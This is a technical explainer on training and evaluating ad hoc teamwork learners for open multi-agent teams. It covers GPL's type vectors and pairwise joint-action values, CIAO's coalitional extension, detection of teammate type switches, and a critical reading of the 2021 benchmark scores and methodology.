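| Steps visible to the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 14 | 53% |
| 10 | 22% |

The network checks for a switch in the middle of its window, so the most accurate version detects one about ten steps late. A shorter window reduces the delay, but the errors outweighed this benefit. With windows of 14 or 10 steps, the team took longer to finish than with a learner that ignored switches.

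Ravula and colleagues also tested the detectors with a teammate that never switched. The version with 20 steps did about as well as the learner that ignored switches. The versions with 14 and 10 steps again did worse, as did an older Bayesian method. Any test of type switching should include this control, because a learner that always treats a switch as likely may do well when switches are common but badly when they are rare.

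*Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) reports a related test in a version of Overcooked with a limited view. Its learner, PACE, played ten episodes, and its partners were replaced without notice after the fifth. When PACE detects a change in its reward, it clears its memory and starts exploring again. It succeeded in 43.5 percent of episodes, compared with 55.3 percent when the partners stayed the same. This difference probably overstates how much success PACE loses by having to detect the change, because it also had only five episodes with each set of partners instead of ten with one set. It would be fairer to compare PACE with a version that is told when the partners change.

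Drawing a new type at each entry, as in the 2021 test, doesn't measure this ability, because the learner can observe the arrival and GPL's memory is reset automatically. A learner could therefore do well in that test and still use an outdated estimate for many steps after a silent switch.

A designer can measure the difference by running the same Wolfpack game in three versions. In the first, a teammate keeps its type. In the second, it disappears halfway through its stay, and a visibly new agent of another type immediately takes over its position. In the third, the teammate switches to that other type with no visible sign. Any loss in performance from the first version to the second comes from working with a different partner, and any further loss in the third comes from having to notice the change.

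Scoring how well an agent detects a change in its teammate is also useful. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) does this for a robot whose collaborator can switch type once, at an unknown time. A detection counts only if it falls within a set window around the true switch. The paper also argues that safety depends on the worst detection rate across plausible conditions, since a robot with a good average can still miss the change nearly always under one of them.

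### What to log and report

The ranges and the cap don't fully determine what a learner experiences, so a test should record what actually happened:

- **Team sizes.** Report the share of steps spent at each size, separately for training and testing. This shows how often the test really uses sizes that the learner hasn't met before.
- **Changes per episode.** Count arrivals and departures separately, and report how many episodes had none. In FortAttack, keep separate counts for defenders and attackers.
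- **Types before and after each change.** A new arrival doesn't always require a new response. If the Wolfpack types fall into the four groups described earlier, 28 percent of returning teammates come back in the same group as before.
- **Time since the last change.** Record it at every step together with the learner's reward. Record the time since each teammate arrived as well, because another teammate may come or go in the meantime.

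The last of these records can show whether the learner improves the longer it works with a teammate. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* uses a similar measure for longer interactions called adaptation gain, which is the average return in the last 20 episodes with a partner minus the average in the first 20. The gains were small on average for every method tested, which suggests the learners weren't adapting much, whatever their overall scores.

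In Wolfpack, an evaluator could compare the learner's average reward in the first ten steps after a teammate arrives with its average in steps 16 to 25. Every stay lasts at least 25 steps unless the episode ends first, so both averages can cover the same teammates. If teammates instead had a fixed chance of leaving at each step, the later average would include only those that happened to stay long enough.

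An increase doesn't prove that the learner has adapted, because a newcomer may need time to reach the prey. The evaluator can check for adaptation by training a second learner that receives each newcomer's type on arrival. If the first learner starts well behind the second and catches up during the newcomer's stay, it is probably working out how its new teammate behaves.

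## Training a learner for a team that changes

Standard neural networks need an input of constant length because their first layer multiplies each number in the input by a separate learned weight. A network built for two teammates has no weights for a third teammate's position.

### Padding and random slots

One workaround is padding, which fills the places of absent teammates with dummy values. Rahman and colleagues used it in 2021 for several of the learners they compared with Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL). Their tests allow up to four teammates, so these learners' networks have four teammate slots, and every position in an empty slot is set to −1.

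However, training allows only two teammates at a time. If they always took slots 1 and 2, slots 3 and 4 would contain only −1 throughout training, and the weights for those slots would never adjust to a real teammate. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each teammate a random free slot when it enters, which it keeps until it leaves.

Assigning teammates to random slots solves only part of the problem. Two teammates can occupy four slots in 12 different ways, and the network has to learn from experience that all 12 require the same behaviour. Also, at most two slots are full in training, but all four can be full in the test. GPL avoids slots by applying the same small networks to every agent and every pair of agents and adding up the results, so a larger team only adds terms to the sum.

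### Type vectors

GPL has three parts. One summarises each agent, another predicts what the teammates will do, and the last estimates how good each combination of actions would be for the learner.

To produce the summary, GPL builds a row of numbers for each agent at each step. The row contains information about that agent, such as its position and (in foraging) its level, followed by shared information such as the positions of objects or prey. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a memory from one step to the next, takes the row as input and outputs a fixed-length list of numbers called the type vector. GPL uses the same LSTM weights for every agent but keeps a separate memory for each.

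GPL keeps a separate memory for each teammate. It deletes the memory when that teammate leaves and starts each newcomer's at zero. It keeps the other memories until the end of the episode, then resets them all.

The name "type vector" is a little misleading. GPL never learns the teammates' true types, and the LSTM's training signal comes only from the errors of the other two parts. Those parts also get all their information about the current state from the type vectors, so two teammates of the same type have different vectors if they stand in different places. However, GPL doesn't need a list of possible types and can compute a vector for a teammate of an unseen type. Rahman and colleagues expect this to work well if the learner has encountered similar behaviour before.

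GPL's inputs may omit useful evidence. As Rahman and colleagues describe them, the rows contain positions and levels but not past actions. In foraging, a teammate that tries to lift an object and fails would then look the same as one standing still. Anyone rebuilding GPL could add each agent's last action to its row.

### Predicting what teammates will do

The agent model is a graph neural network that represents each agent as a node connected to every other node. Each node starts with its agent's type vector and updates it with information from the other nodes. A small network then uses each teammate's updated vector to predict the probability of each action. All nodes share the same weights, so agents can join or leave without any change to the model.

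Let q(aⱼ) be the predicted probability that teammate j takes action aⱼ. After each step, the learner sees which action the teammate took, and training reduces −log q(aⱼ) for that action. This loss is about 1.61 if the model gave the action a probability of 0.2, and about 0.51 if it gave 0.6.

The model assumes that teammates choose independently, given the situation and their type vectors. This can be wrong if, for example, two teammates always go the same way, left half the time and right half the time. The model would give a probability of 1/4 to each of the four combinations of directions, although two of them never happen.

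### The value of a joint action

Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of the learner's own action, which can give that action credit it doesn't deserve. If the learner wanders about in FortAttack while its teammates save the fort, Q-learning raises its estimate for wandering. GPL instead estimates the value of everyone's actions together:

Q(a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

Here a is the joint action of all the agents present. The first sum runs over every agent, including the learner, and the second over every pair of agents. Qⱼ(aⱼ) is what agent j's action contributes by itself to the learner's return, and Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ) is what the actions of j and k contribute in combination. Both terms also depend on the type vectors, which the notation leaves out.

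One small network computes each agent j's individual term from j's type vector and the learner's. Another produces a matrix Mⱼ for each agent, with K rows and one column per action. The product MⱼᵀMₖ gives the full table of pair terms for agents j and k. With 1,000 actions, the table has a million entries, but two matrices with K = 5 have only 10,000 in total. Rahman and colleagues used K = 5, which doesn't reduce the number of entries in Wolfpack, where agents have only five actions.

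### From joint actions to the learner's choice

The learner can't simply pick the best joint action, because it controls only its own part of it. GPL therefore averages over what the teammates are likely to do. If i is the learner, the value of its action aᵢ is

Q̄(aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Σⱼ Σ_aⱼ q(aⱼ) [Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)] + Σⱼₖ Σ_aⱼ Σ_aₖ q(aⱼ) q(aₖ) Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ)

In this formula, j and k stand for teammates only, and Σ_aⱼ is a sum over teammate j's possible actions. The formula follows from the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each term involves at most two agents, so the probabilities of the other agents' actions add up to 1 and drop out. The derivation is the same for any number of teammates.

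It also makes the calculation much cheaper. If each of k agents has n actions, there are nᵏ joint actions, but only kn individual terms and n²k(k − 1)/2 pair terms. With five actions each, as in Wolfpack, the numbers are:

| Agents in the team | Joint actions | Individual and pair terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 90 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 275 |
| 9 | 1,953,125 | 945 |

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with team size, while the number of terms in GPL's formula grows only with its square.

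Only Qᵢ and the learner's own pair terms, Qᵢⱼ, affect which action is best, because the remaining terms add the same amount to every action's value. GPL still needs those terms in training, since they affect its estimate of future return.

In both papers, the formula for Q(a) sums over all j and k that differ. Read literally, this counts each pair twice, while the papers' averaging formula counts each of the learner's pairs once. The formulas above count every pair once. A program that mixes the two conventions trains one set of values but chooses actions using a different set.

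### A worked example

Suppose the learner and one teammate stand beside an object that neither can lift alone. Moving away towards another object is worth 0.5 to the learner. Loading, which means trying to lift the object, is worth 2 if the teammate also loads and 0 otherwise. In GPL's terms, Qᵢ(move) = 0.5, Qᵢⱼ(load, load) = 2, and everything else is zero. If the agent model predicts that the teammate will load with probability p, then

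Q̄(move) = 0.5 and Q̄(load) = 2p

| Situation | Value of moving | Value of loading | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teammate present, p = 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Move |
| Teammate present, p = 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | Load |
| No teammate | 0.5 | 0 | Move |

The best action changes when p passes 0.25. The joint-action values are the same in the first two rows, so predicting the teammate better is enough to change the learner's behaviour.

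When the teammate disappears, both sums over teammates are empty and only Qᵢ remains. Loading is then worth nothing, so the learner moves away at once, with no need for further training or a placeholder for the missing teammate. If a new teammate arrives, the pair term returns. The first prediction about the newcomer depends on its current position and a blank memory, and later predictions also depend on what it has done since arriving.

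Rahman and colleagues considered two other ways to choose an action. An optimistic learner would look for the best joint action and do its part. It would load even when p = 0.2, because loading together is worth 2, and would earn 0.4 on average instead of 0.5. A learner could also draw random actions for its teammates from the agent model. With one draw at p = 0.2, it would value loading at 2 a fifth of the time and at 0 otherwise, so its estimates would be right on average but vary widely.

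### Learning the values

GPL learns the value terms by comparing its estimate for one step with the reward it receives and its estimate for the next:

loss = ½(Q(a) − y)², where y = r + γ × (highest Q̄ at the next step)

Q(a) uses the actions that all agents took. The target y uses the averaged value Q̄ because the teammates' next actions are unknown. A slowly changing copy of the network computes the target, which makes training more stable.

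A teammate's departure changes the target used to train the learner. Suppose γ = 0.9, the current step brings no reward, and the learner's best next action is worth 1.2 if its teammate stays and 0.5 if it leaves. The target is then 1.08 if the teammate stays and 0.45 if it leaves. If the teammate leaves 20 percent of the time, Q(a) settles near the weighted average, 0.954. GPL can therefore account for the risk of a departure without a separate model of who will leave.

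This version, called GPL-Q, always takes the action with the highest value except when exploring. GPL-SPI, short for soft policy iteration, chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q̄/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. If two actions have values of 0.5 and 1.2 and τ = 0.5, it takes the better one about 80 percent of the time. GPL-SPI's target is the average of the action values, weighted by these probabilities, instead of the highest value.

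Rahman and colleagues collected experience from 16 copies of the environment in parallel and updated the networks every four steps. They didn't keep a large store of old experience, because the LSTM has to process steps in order and storing long sequences takes a lot of memory. In the grid games, GPL-Q began by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions fell to 5 percent over the first three quarters of training.

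### Learning by watching teammates

GPL uses the same network to compute the pair terms for every pair, so it can apply what it learns about one defender to another. In FortAttack, an untrained learner rarely shoots an attacker, but it can see its teammates do so. If higher returns follow their hits, the network learns to assign a higher value to a defender shooting an attacker within range. The learner is also a defender, so its estimate of the value of shooting rises too.

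Rahman and colleagues tracked this pair term over 100 checkpoints during training. Its correlation with the learner's return was 0.85, and soon after it began to rise, the learner became clearly more accurate at shooting than learners without pair terms. They conclude that the joint action value is the main cause of GPL's advantage. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, because most things that improve during training correlate with each other. A more direct test would be to train a version of GPL with one network for the learner's pairs and a separate one for pairs of other agents. If the advantage comes from watching teammates, this version should take much longer to learn to shoot.

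They also checked the simpler learners, which have no pair terms, by comparing the values these learners assign to states with and without an attacker in some defender's range. None valued states with an attacker in range clearly more. But an attacker in range may also be close enough to shoot back or reach the fort, so a low value for such a state isn't necessarily a mistake.

### What the baselines isolate

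Four of the six methods that Rahman and colleagues compared with GPL are versions of it with parts missing. They all use the LSTM and Q-learning, but they estimate the value of the learner's action directly:

| Learner | Graph network for values | Predicts teammates' actions | Use of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QL | No | No | None |
| QL-AM | No | Yes | Extra inputs |
| GNN | Yes | No | None |
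| GNN-AM | Yes | Yes | Extra inputs |
| GPL | Yes | Yes | Weights in the averaging formula |

QL and QL-AM use padding. GNN and GNN-AM use attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight to give each of the other agents, which lets both learners handle any team size. Comparing QL with GNN shows the effect of the graph network. Comparing either one with its AM version shows whether predictions help as extra inputs. GNN-AM is the closest to GPL, and GPL's higher scores in all three games suggest that it matters how a learner uses its predictions as well as whether it has them.

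GPL differs from GNN-AM both in dividing the value into individual and pair terms and in averaging over predictions, but no baseline has only one of these features. A useful extra baseline would be GPL with every q(aⱼ) replaced by an equal probability for each action. Any drop in performance compared with full GPL would show how much the predictions contribute. In the worked example, this learner would always set p to 0.5 and load, even beside a teammate that almost never loads.

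The other two baselines, MADDPG and DGN, train a whole team jointly. MADDPG is for closed teams, while DGN uses a graph network and can handle open ones. Rahman and colleagues trained a team with each method, then put one of its agents among the usual test teammates. Both agents did poorly, as expected given that they had trained only with their own teams. But neither had an LSTM, so lack of memory could explain some of the difference.

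Tuning is less of a concern because Rahman and colleagues chose the network sizes and settings for the grid games to suit QL, then reused them for the other methods. If anything, this favours QL over GPL.

### Where pair terms fail

Some tasks depend on three or more agents in a way that no sum of pair terms can express. Suppose the learner and two teammates all have level 1 and stand beside a level-3 object. Loading earns the learner 3 if all three load and nothing otherwise, while moving away is worth 0.5. If all eight combinations of loading and moving are equally common in training, the best fit using only individual and pair terms is wrong by 0.375 for each combination.

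These errors can change the learner's decision. If only one teammate loads, the learner should move, because loading is worth 0. But the fitted values are 0.375 for loading and 0.125 for moving, so the learner loads and gets nothing.

Wolfpack has a milder version of this problem. For a hunter beside a prey, a first partner raises the immediate reward from −0.5 to 4, but a second raises it only to 6. The value of one partner therefore depends on whether there is another. GPL's pair term for the learner and one teammate can't reflect this, because its inputs are those two agents' type vectors, and these contain no information about where a third agent is.

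Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the pairwise form can lower returns with some reward functions, and suggest learning which agents to connect. That would reduce computation in large teams, but wouldn't by itself add terms that involve three agents together. They also warn that GPL may do badly when teams change very quickly, because the LSTM takes time to form a useful type vector.

### When the learner sees only part of the game

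For a learner with a limited view, Rahman and colleagues extended GPL in 2023 with three ways of estimating what it can't see. Each approximates a belief, which is a probability for every possible situation given what the learner has observed and done. In principle, the learner could update its belief exactly with Bayes' rule:

new belief ∝ (probability of the latest observation) × (probability of the change in state, team and types) × (probability of the teammates' last actions) × old belief

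The exact calculation would have to cover every possible combination of positions, types and actions, which is rarely feasible.

**Autoencoder.** A recurrent encoder network compresses the observations and the learner's own actions into one vector per teammate. A decoder network learns to reconstruct who is present, the state and the teammates' actions. GPL then uses the vectors as its type vectors and the decoder as its agent model. This is the simplest of the three methods, but a single reconstruction can be a poor summary of several possibilities. If a hidden teammate is equally likely to be on the far left or the far right, the guess with the smallest squared error is the middle, which is wrong in both cases.

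**Variational autoencoder.** The encoder produces a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. The learner draws several samples, computes its action values for each and averages them. The printed formula weights each sample by its probability density, but likely vectors already appear more often among the samples. This counts their likelihood twice, so the learner acts on an average that understates the uncertainty in its model. An unweighted average would avoid this.

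**Particle filter.** The learner keeps a set of complete guesses, called particles. Each one specifies who is present, their states, their types and their last actions, and has a weight for how well it fits the observations. At each step, the method does the following:

1. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with high weights.
2. In each particle, it guesses the teammates' last actions, then who is present and in what state, and then updates the types.
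3. It gives more weight to particles that make the learner's latest observation likely. The guesses in step 2 already make use of that observation, so the new weight includes a correction for this.

The value of an action is the weighted average of its values across the particles. Each particle has room for every agent that could take part, so the designer has to know the number of possible agents beforehand.

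The earlier game with a screen shows why the number of particles matters. After a failed pull, the hidden place is empty with probability 1/3, and trying the heavy object again is worthwhile only if the learner is more than 83 percent sure that the place is empty. With a single particle, the learner is certain a third of the time that the place is empty, and so wrongly tries the heavy object. With five independent, equally weighted particles, it makes this mistake only when the place is empty in all five, which happens 0.4 percent of the time.

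Rahman and colleagues ran the particle filter with one, five and ten particles. It tracked whether unseen teammates were present better than the two autoencoder methods did, but both of those methods earned higher returns. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the particle filter has too many networks to train and needs more particles and more experience.

In all three methods, the learner acts on its limited view, but its networks also train on the full state and the teammates' true actions. A simulator can easily supply this extra information, but a real robot team often can't. Plain GPL, a comparison method, didn't learn to reconstruct the full state, so the extra information may explain part of any advantage the three methods have over it.

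### CIAO: the team as a coalition

In 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed a theoretical basis for GPL's sum of individual and pair terms, and a modified method called CIAO (Cooperative game theory Inspired Ad hoc teamwork in Open teams). They start from the coalitional affinity game, in which each agent gets a value, called its affinity, from every other agent in its group, and its value for the group is the sum of these affinities. They also let an agent have some value on its own.

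A team is stable, or in the strict core, if no subgroup could split off and make at least one of its members better off and none worse off. Suppose agent 1 is the learner, and affinities are the same in both directions: 2 between agents 1 and 2, 1 between agents 1 and 3, and −1 between agents 2 and 3. In the full team, the agents' affinities add up to 3, 1 and 0. No subgroup could do better by splitting off in this way, so the team is stable. If the learner acts differently and its affinity with agent 3 falls to 0.5, agent 3's total drops to −0.5 and it would be better off alone.

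In CIAO's version of the game, affinities depend on the state and on what each agent does, so the learner can influence them. Wang and colleagues define the learner's best policy as the one that maximises the team's total value over time. They link this definition to stability through a theorem about symmetric affinities. They then set this total equal to the learner's ordinary reward, so in practice CIAO solves the same kind of reinforcement learning problem as GPL.

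CIAO makes two changes to GPL's value model. First, pair terms must be symmetric and can't be negative. Second, the loss includes a penalty, called a regulariser, that ties the individual terms together. Its form depends on which agents are connected:

- CIAO-C connects every pair, as GPL does. It adds λ × Σⱼ ½(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)², which pushes each teammate's individual term towards the learner's.
- CIAO-S connects the learner to each teammate but not the teammates to each other, like a star. It adds λ × ½(Σⱼ Qⱼ − Qᵢ)², which pushes the learner's term towards the sum of its teammates' terms.

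The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the learner's term is 2 and two teammates' terms are 1 each, CIAO-S adds no penalty and CIAO-C adds λ. If all three terms are 2, CIAO-C adds no penalty and CIAO-S adds 2λ. With nine agents, CIAO-S evaluates eight pairs and CIAO-C evaluates 36.

### How far the theory explains CIAO

Stability matters less in CIAO than one would expect from its theory. If no pair contributes a negative value, no agent can gain by leaving, so the full team is stable whatever the learner does. Only the total reward then distinguishes a good action from a bad one. Stability also doesn't predict departures in Level-Based Foraging and Wolfpack, the games Wang and colleagues used, because a timer determines when agents leave.

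The theory's equation for updating values also assumes that nobody new joins the team at the next step, so it covers departures but not arrivals. Wang and colleagues argue that steps with arrivals are rare enough to ignore. In Wolfpack with two teammates who each return about every 50 steps, for example, only about 4 percent of steps include an arrival. They also trained a version that discards these steps, and it performed about the same with up to five agents. Ignoring arrivals therefore seems harmless in these games, but it might not be in a team where they are constant.

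Another assumption is that rewards are never negative. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a constant to every reward if necessary and say that this leaves the goal unchanged. That is true in Wolfpack, where all episodes are equally long. In FortAttack, where they didn't test CIAO, episode lengths vary, so the constant would reward the learner for each extra step.

### CIAO's results

Wang and colleagues trained CIAO-C, CIAO-S and GPL-Q in teams of up to three agents, then tested them in teams of up to five and up to nine, using five random seeds. CIAO-C scored higher than GPL-Q in most of these tests. CIAO-S, the star version, seemed to work better in smaller teams, and CIAO-C, the complete version, in larger ones. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a learner in a large team has to influence some teammates through others, which only CIAO-C can represent.

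CIAO and GPL-Q were also compared in teams of up to five with two kinds of new teammate pool. The training and test pools shared a single type in one setting and none in the other. CIAO generally did better than GPL-Q here too, and its star version did better than its complete one. This is a harder test of working with new partners than the 2021 one, which had no unseen types.

Wang and colleagues also trained altered versions of CIAO to see which of their changes mattered. Forcing the pair terms to be negative made the results much worse, which they regard as support for the theory. But this test only compares the constraint with its opposite. GPL-Q is the fairer comparison because its pair terms can have either sign, and CIAO's advantage over it was much less consistent. Versions with other rules for the individual terms, such as fixing them at zero, also did worse overall.

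CIAO's scores are comparable only with the GPL-Q scores in the same paper, because the training curves there run to 12.8 million steps in Wolfpack and 16 million in foraging, at least twice as long as in the 2021 experiments.

### Newer methods for changing teams

GPL has no obvious successor for open ad hoc teamwork. The 2025 survey *Graph Neural Networks, Deep Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Topic Modeling* still uses GPL and its 2023 extension as its examples of graph-based learning for open teams. More recent methods tend either to include uncontrolled teammates but keep the team closed, as Wang and colleagues' 2026 method does, or to let the team change during an episode but train all of its members.

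The second group has concentrated on credit assignment, the problem of working out whose actions led to a reward. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) explains why turnover makes this difficult. An agent may leave before its actions produce a reward, and methods that divide a team's reward among a fixed set of members have to recalculate the shares for each new team.

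*Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes handling these changes with a network that has access to the whole game during training. The network estimates the return from the history, the joint action and a short description of which agents have just joined or left. The description can include a newcomer's abilities and whether it has taken over a departing agent's position. In the earlier example, the same action led to a target of 1.08 if the teammate stayed and 0.45 if it left. GPL averages the two targets, while a network that receives the event as input can learn them separately, so a badly timed departure doesn't lower its estimate of the value of the action itself.

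The idea could be adapted for ad hoc teamwork, at least where the learner has a full view. The learner sees arrivals and departures after they happen, so it could use them in training, although it couldn't include a newcomer's hidden type. When it chooses an action, it doesn't yet know who will leave, so it would still have to average over the possible events.

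## Running the test and reading the scores

The 2021 test by Rahman and colleagues became the template for later work, such as the 2024 tests of CIAO by Wang and colleagues. The 2021 scores leave little doubt that GPL outperformed the methods it was compared with, but they are much weaker evidence about why it did or how well it would work with new kinds of partners.

### The 2021 procedure

1. Train each learner eight times, with different random seeds, in teams of up to three agents. Training lasts 6.4 million steps in the grid games and 16 million in FortAttack.
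2. Save the learner every 160,000 steps and measure its return under the training conditions. This produces 40 saved versions, called checkpoints, in the grid games and 100 in FortAttack.
3. For each method, find the checkpoint with the highest return, averaged over the eight runs.
4. Raise the team-size cap to five, run the eight networks saved at that checkpoint, and report their average return with a 95 percent confidence interval.

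Training is long compared with the number of types. In Wolfpack, the 6.4 million training steps make up 32,000 episodes. If two teammates take turns as described earlier, the learner encounters each of the nine types roughly 28,000 times before the test begins.

Choosing the checkpoint by its training return is good practice, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually partly luck. Since the test is a new run, this luck doesn't carry over to the test score, but it would inflate the score if the evaluator chose the checkpoint by its test return. For example, if 40 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measurement will be too high by about 2.2 on average. With 100 checkpoints, it will be too high by about 2.5.

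The procedure hides unstable training, because a learner that peaks halfway through and then gets worse can receive the same score as one that stays at its peak. Reporting the final checkpoint's score next to the chosen checkpoint's score would show the difference.

### The scores

These are the average test returns, with teams of up to five agents:

| Learner | Level-Based Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
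|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-SPI | 2.40 ± 0.16 | 37.61 ± 1.69 | 16.82 ± 1.92 |
| GPL-Q | 2.32 ± 0.22 | 36.36 ± 1.71 | 14.20 ± 2.42 |
| GNN-AM | 1.80 ± 0.11 | 30.87 ± 0.95 | 8.12 ± 0.74 |
| GNN | 2.07 ± 0.13 | 8.88 ± 1.57 | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
| QL-AM | 1.22 ± 0.29 | 14.24 ± 2.65 | −3.51 ± 1.51 |
| QL | 1.41 ± 0.14 | 20.57 ± 1.95 | −3.51 ± 0.60 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 ± 0.10 | 19.20 ± 2.22 | −4.83 ± 1.24 |
| DGN | 0.64 ± 0.9 | 2.18 ± 0.66 | −5.98 ± 0.82 |

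DGN's interval in foraging is probably a misprint for 0.09, since every other entry has two decimal places.

GPL has a large lead in Wolfpack and FortAttack, but its lead in foraging depends on the version. A rough interval for the difference between two methods has a half-width of √(a² + b²), where a and b are the half-widths of their own intervals. In foraging, GPL-SPI beats GNN by 0.33 ± 0.21, so its lead is probably real, but GPL-Q's lead of 0.25 ± 0.26 could be zero. Among the foraging scores, the 2021 paper marks only GPL-SPI's as significantly better than those of the simpler learners. In 2023, Rahman and colleagues wrote that the GPL methods significantly outperform both GNN and GNN-AM, which is too strong a claim for GPL-Q in foraging.

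Results were similar in a supplementary experiment, where the learner trained in teams of two and then played in teams of other sizes. GPL-Q again did better than the four simpler learners in Wolfpack and FortAttack, but in foraging it was not significantly different from GNN or GNN-AM. As shown earlier, a foraging learner can often collect objects without help, so a better model of teammates may make little difference.

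The two versions of GPL are too close to rank. Their largest gap is in FortAttack, where GPL-SPI leads by 2.62 ± 3.09.

### What the intervals cover

The intervals describe how much the average varies between sets of training runs, and a single run varies much more. If GPL-Q's FortAttack interval comes from the averages of its eight runs, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.9, and one more run could plausibly have a return anywhere from 7 to 21. Someone who rebuilds GPL, trains it once and gets a return of 8 has not necessarily made a mistake, even though 8 is GNN-AM's average.

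All eight runs use the same pool of teammates, so the intervals don't include the variation that would come from a different pool. More seeds would narrow the intervals but wouldn't make the scores a better guide to performance with new partners. An evaluator who wants a better guide has to build several pools and repeat the test with each.

### Which teams are new

With nine types, the number of possible teams grows quickly with the cap. Rahman and colleagues allow up to two teammates beside the learner in training and up to four in testing. Ignoring order, and allowing several teammates of one type, the compositions are:

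| Teammates present | Compositions | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | Yes |
| 3 | 165 | No |
| 4 | 495 | No |

That makes 55 compositions in training and 715 in testing, so 660 of the test compositions, or 92 percent, are unseen. Every member of these teams has a type seen in training.

The 92 percent figure also overstates how often the learner meets a new group. As calculated earlier, if exactly four teammates exist in Wolfpack, about 52 percent of the test is played with teams no larger than those in training.

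Many of the new groups may also require familiar behaviour. The nine Wolfpack types seem to need only about four different responses. Grouped by the response they need, teammates can form 15 compositions in training and 70 in testing. In FortAttack, the five types of guard give the defending side 21 compositions in training and 126 in testing. In foraging, the nine types become 27 kinds of teammate if agents of different levels are counted separately, which gives 406 compositions in training and 31,465 in testing.

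A more serious limitation is that every new composition is also a larger team than any in training, so a low score could be due to either the mixture of types or the team's size. A designer can separate the two by holding out some pairs. For example, the designer could keep waiting hunters and teammate-aware hunters from appearing together in training, then test the learner with those pairs while leaving the cap at three. A second test could raise the cap but give all the teammates in an episode the same type, which would test size without mixing types.

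### Why the training and test returns can't be compared

The higher cap used in testing changes the pack sizes in Wolfpack, the competition for objects in foraging and the number of attackers in FortAttack. A learner's return can therefore rise or fall even if it adapts equally well under both caps, so subtracting the test return from the training return does not isolate the loss from meeting larger teams.

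A fairer reference is a second learner that trains with the cap of five. Suppose it gets a return of 42 in a Wolfpack test with that cap, and the learner that trained with the cap of three gets 37. The difference of 5 is an estimate of how much the second learner gained from practising in large teams. Both returns come from the same test, so the changed rewards affect them equally.

### The agents that really met strangers

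Only the two jointly trained baselines, MADDPG and DGN, met the test types for the first time in the test. Rahman and colleagues attribute their low scores to the difficulty of working with strangers. They also ran the same agents with the partners they had trained with:

| Agent and game | With the usual test types | With its training partners |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, foraging | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| MADDPG, Wolfpack | 19.20 | −1.15 |
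| MADDPG, FortAttack | −4.83 | 0.03 |
| DGN, foraging | 0.64 | 1.65 |
| DGN, Wolfpack | 2.18 | 9.36 |
| DGN, FortAttack | −5.98 | −8.13 |

In teams of up to three, the agents did better with their own partners than with strangers, as Rahman and colleagues expected. But these scores are for teams of up to five, where the agents did better with strangers in three of six cases. Their low scores are therefore poor evidence about the effect of playing with strangers. In several cases, joint training seems not to have produced a team that could play the larger game.

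In Wolfpack, MADDPG averages −1.15 with its own partners. A capture is worth at least 4 points to each hunter in the pack, so the agent caught almost nothing. With teammates of the usual test types it scores 19.20, which is about half of GPL's score and statistically no different from QL's. The teammates are probably responsible for most of that score, since several of them head for the nearest prey whatever the learner does.

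An evaluator could check this by running a learner that acts at random with the same teammates, similar to the idle learner suggested for FortAttack. If the random learner earned 15 points, for example, QL's 20.57 would be a small improvement over it and GPL's 37.61 a large one.

### What the simpler learners leave unsettled

Rahman and colleagues conclude that graph networks are important for coping with larger teams. Their main evidence is from foraging, where GNN and GNN-AM did about as well as QL and QL-AM in training but clearly better in the test. The Wolfpack scores conflict with that conclusion. Plain GNN gets 8.88, less than half of QL's 20.57, although QL uses padding and has no graph network.

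Predicting teammates' actions helps just as unevenly when the predictions serve only as extra inputs. The three games provide six comparisons between a learner with these inputs and the same learner without them. The inputs clearly helped once, raising GNN's Wolfpack score from 8.88 to 30.87, and clearly hurt twice, with GNN in foraging and QL in Wolfpack. In the other three comparisons, the difference was too small to tell whether they helped or hurt. GPL, which uses predictions as weights instead, did well in every game, but it also differs from GNN-AM in how it divides up the value.

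Tuning may explain part of this pattern. The settings for the two grid games suited QL, which makes GPL's lead there more convincing. GNN's low score in Wolfpack is less informative because different settings might have raised it.

In FortAttack, by contrast, the tuning favored GPL. After QL had failed to learn with every configuration they tried, Rahman and colleagues looked for settings that worked for GPL and used them for the other methods. QL's failure is therefore fairly robust. The results for GNN and GNN-AM are less so, because both were run with GPL's settings without a search of their own. Tuning may explain part of GPL-SPI's lead of almost 9 points over GNN-AM.

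Anyone repeating the test should give each method the same number of trial configurations and publish that number. If this takes too much compute, the next best choice is to tune the strongest competing method, because a win for the new method is then harder to attribute to uneven tuning.

### What separates the FortAttack scores

Much of the gap between GPL-SPI's 16.82 and QL's −3.51 is probably a difference in basic skill rather than teamwork. Under the 2021 rewards, a learner that fires five times, hits nobody and then gets shot has a return of −3.5 before discounting. QL's average is consistent with a learner that usually dies early, though other mixtures of outcomes could produce the same number.

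The supplementary experiment mentioned earlier, with one type of guard and one attacker strategy, supports this reading. The learner had no types to tell apart, yet GPL-Q still did better than the simpler learners with each of the two guard types that Rahman and colleagues tried. At least part of its advantage in FortAttack must therefore come from something other than recognising types.

Rahman and colleagues think the source is what GPL learns about shooting. They ran GPL-Q for 480,000 steps at each checkpoint and measured how much value its pair term gave to agent j shooting at opponent k, averaged over k's possible actions:

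Q̄ⱼₖ = (1 / number of actions) × Σ_aₖ Qⱼₖ(shoot, aₖ)
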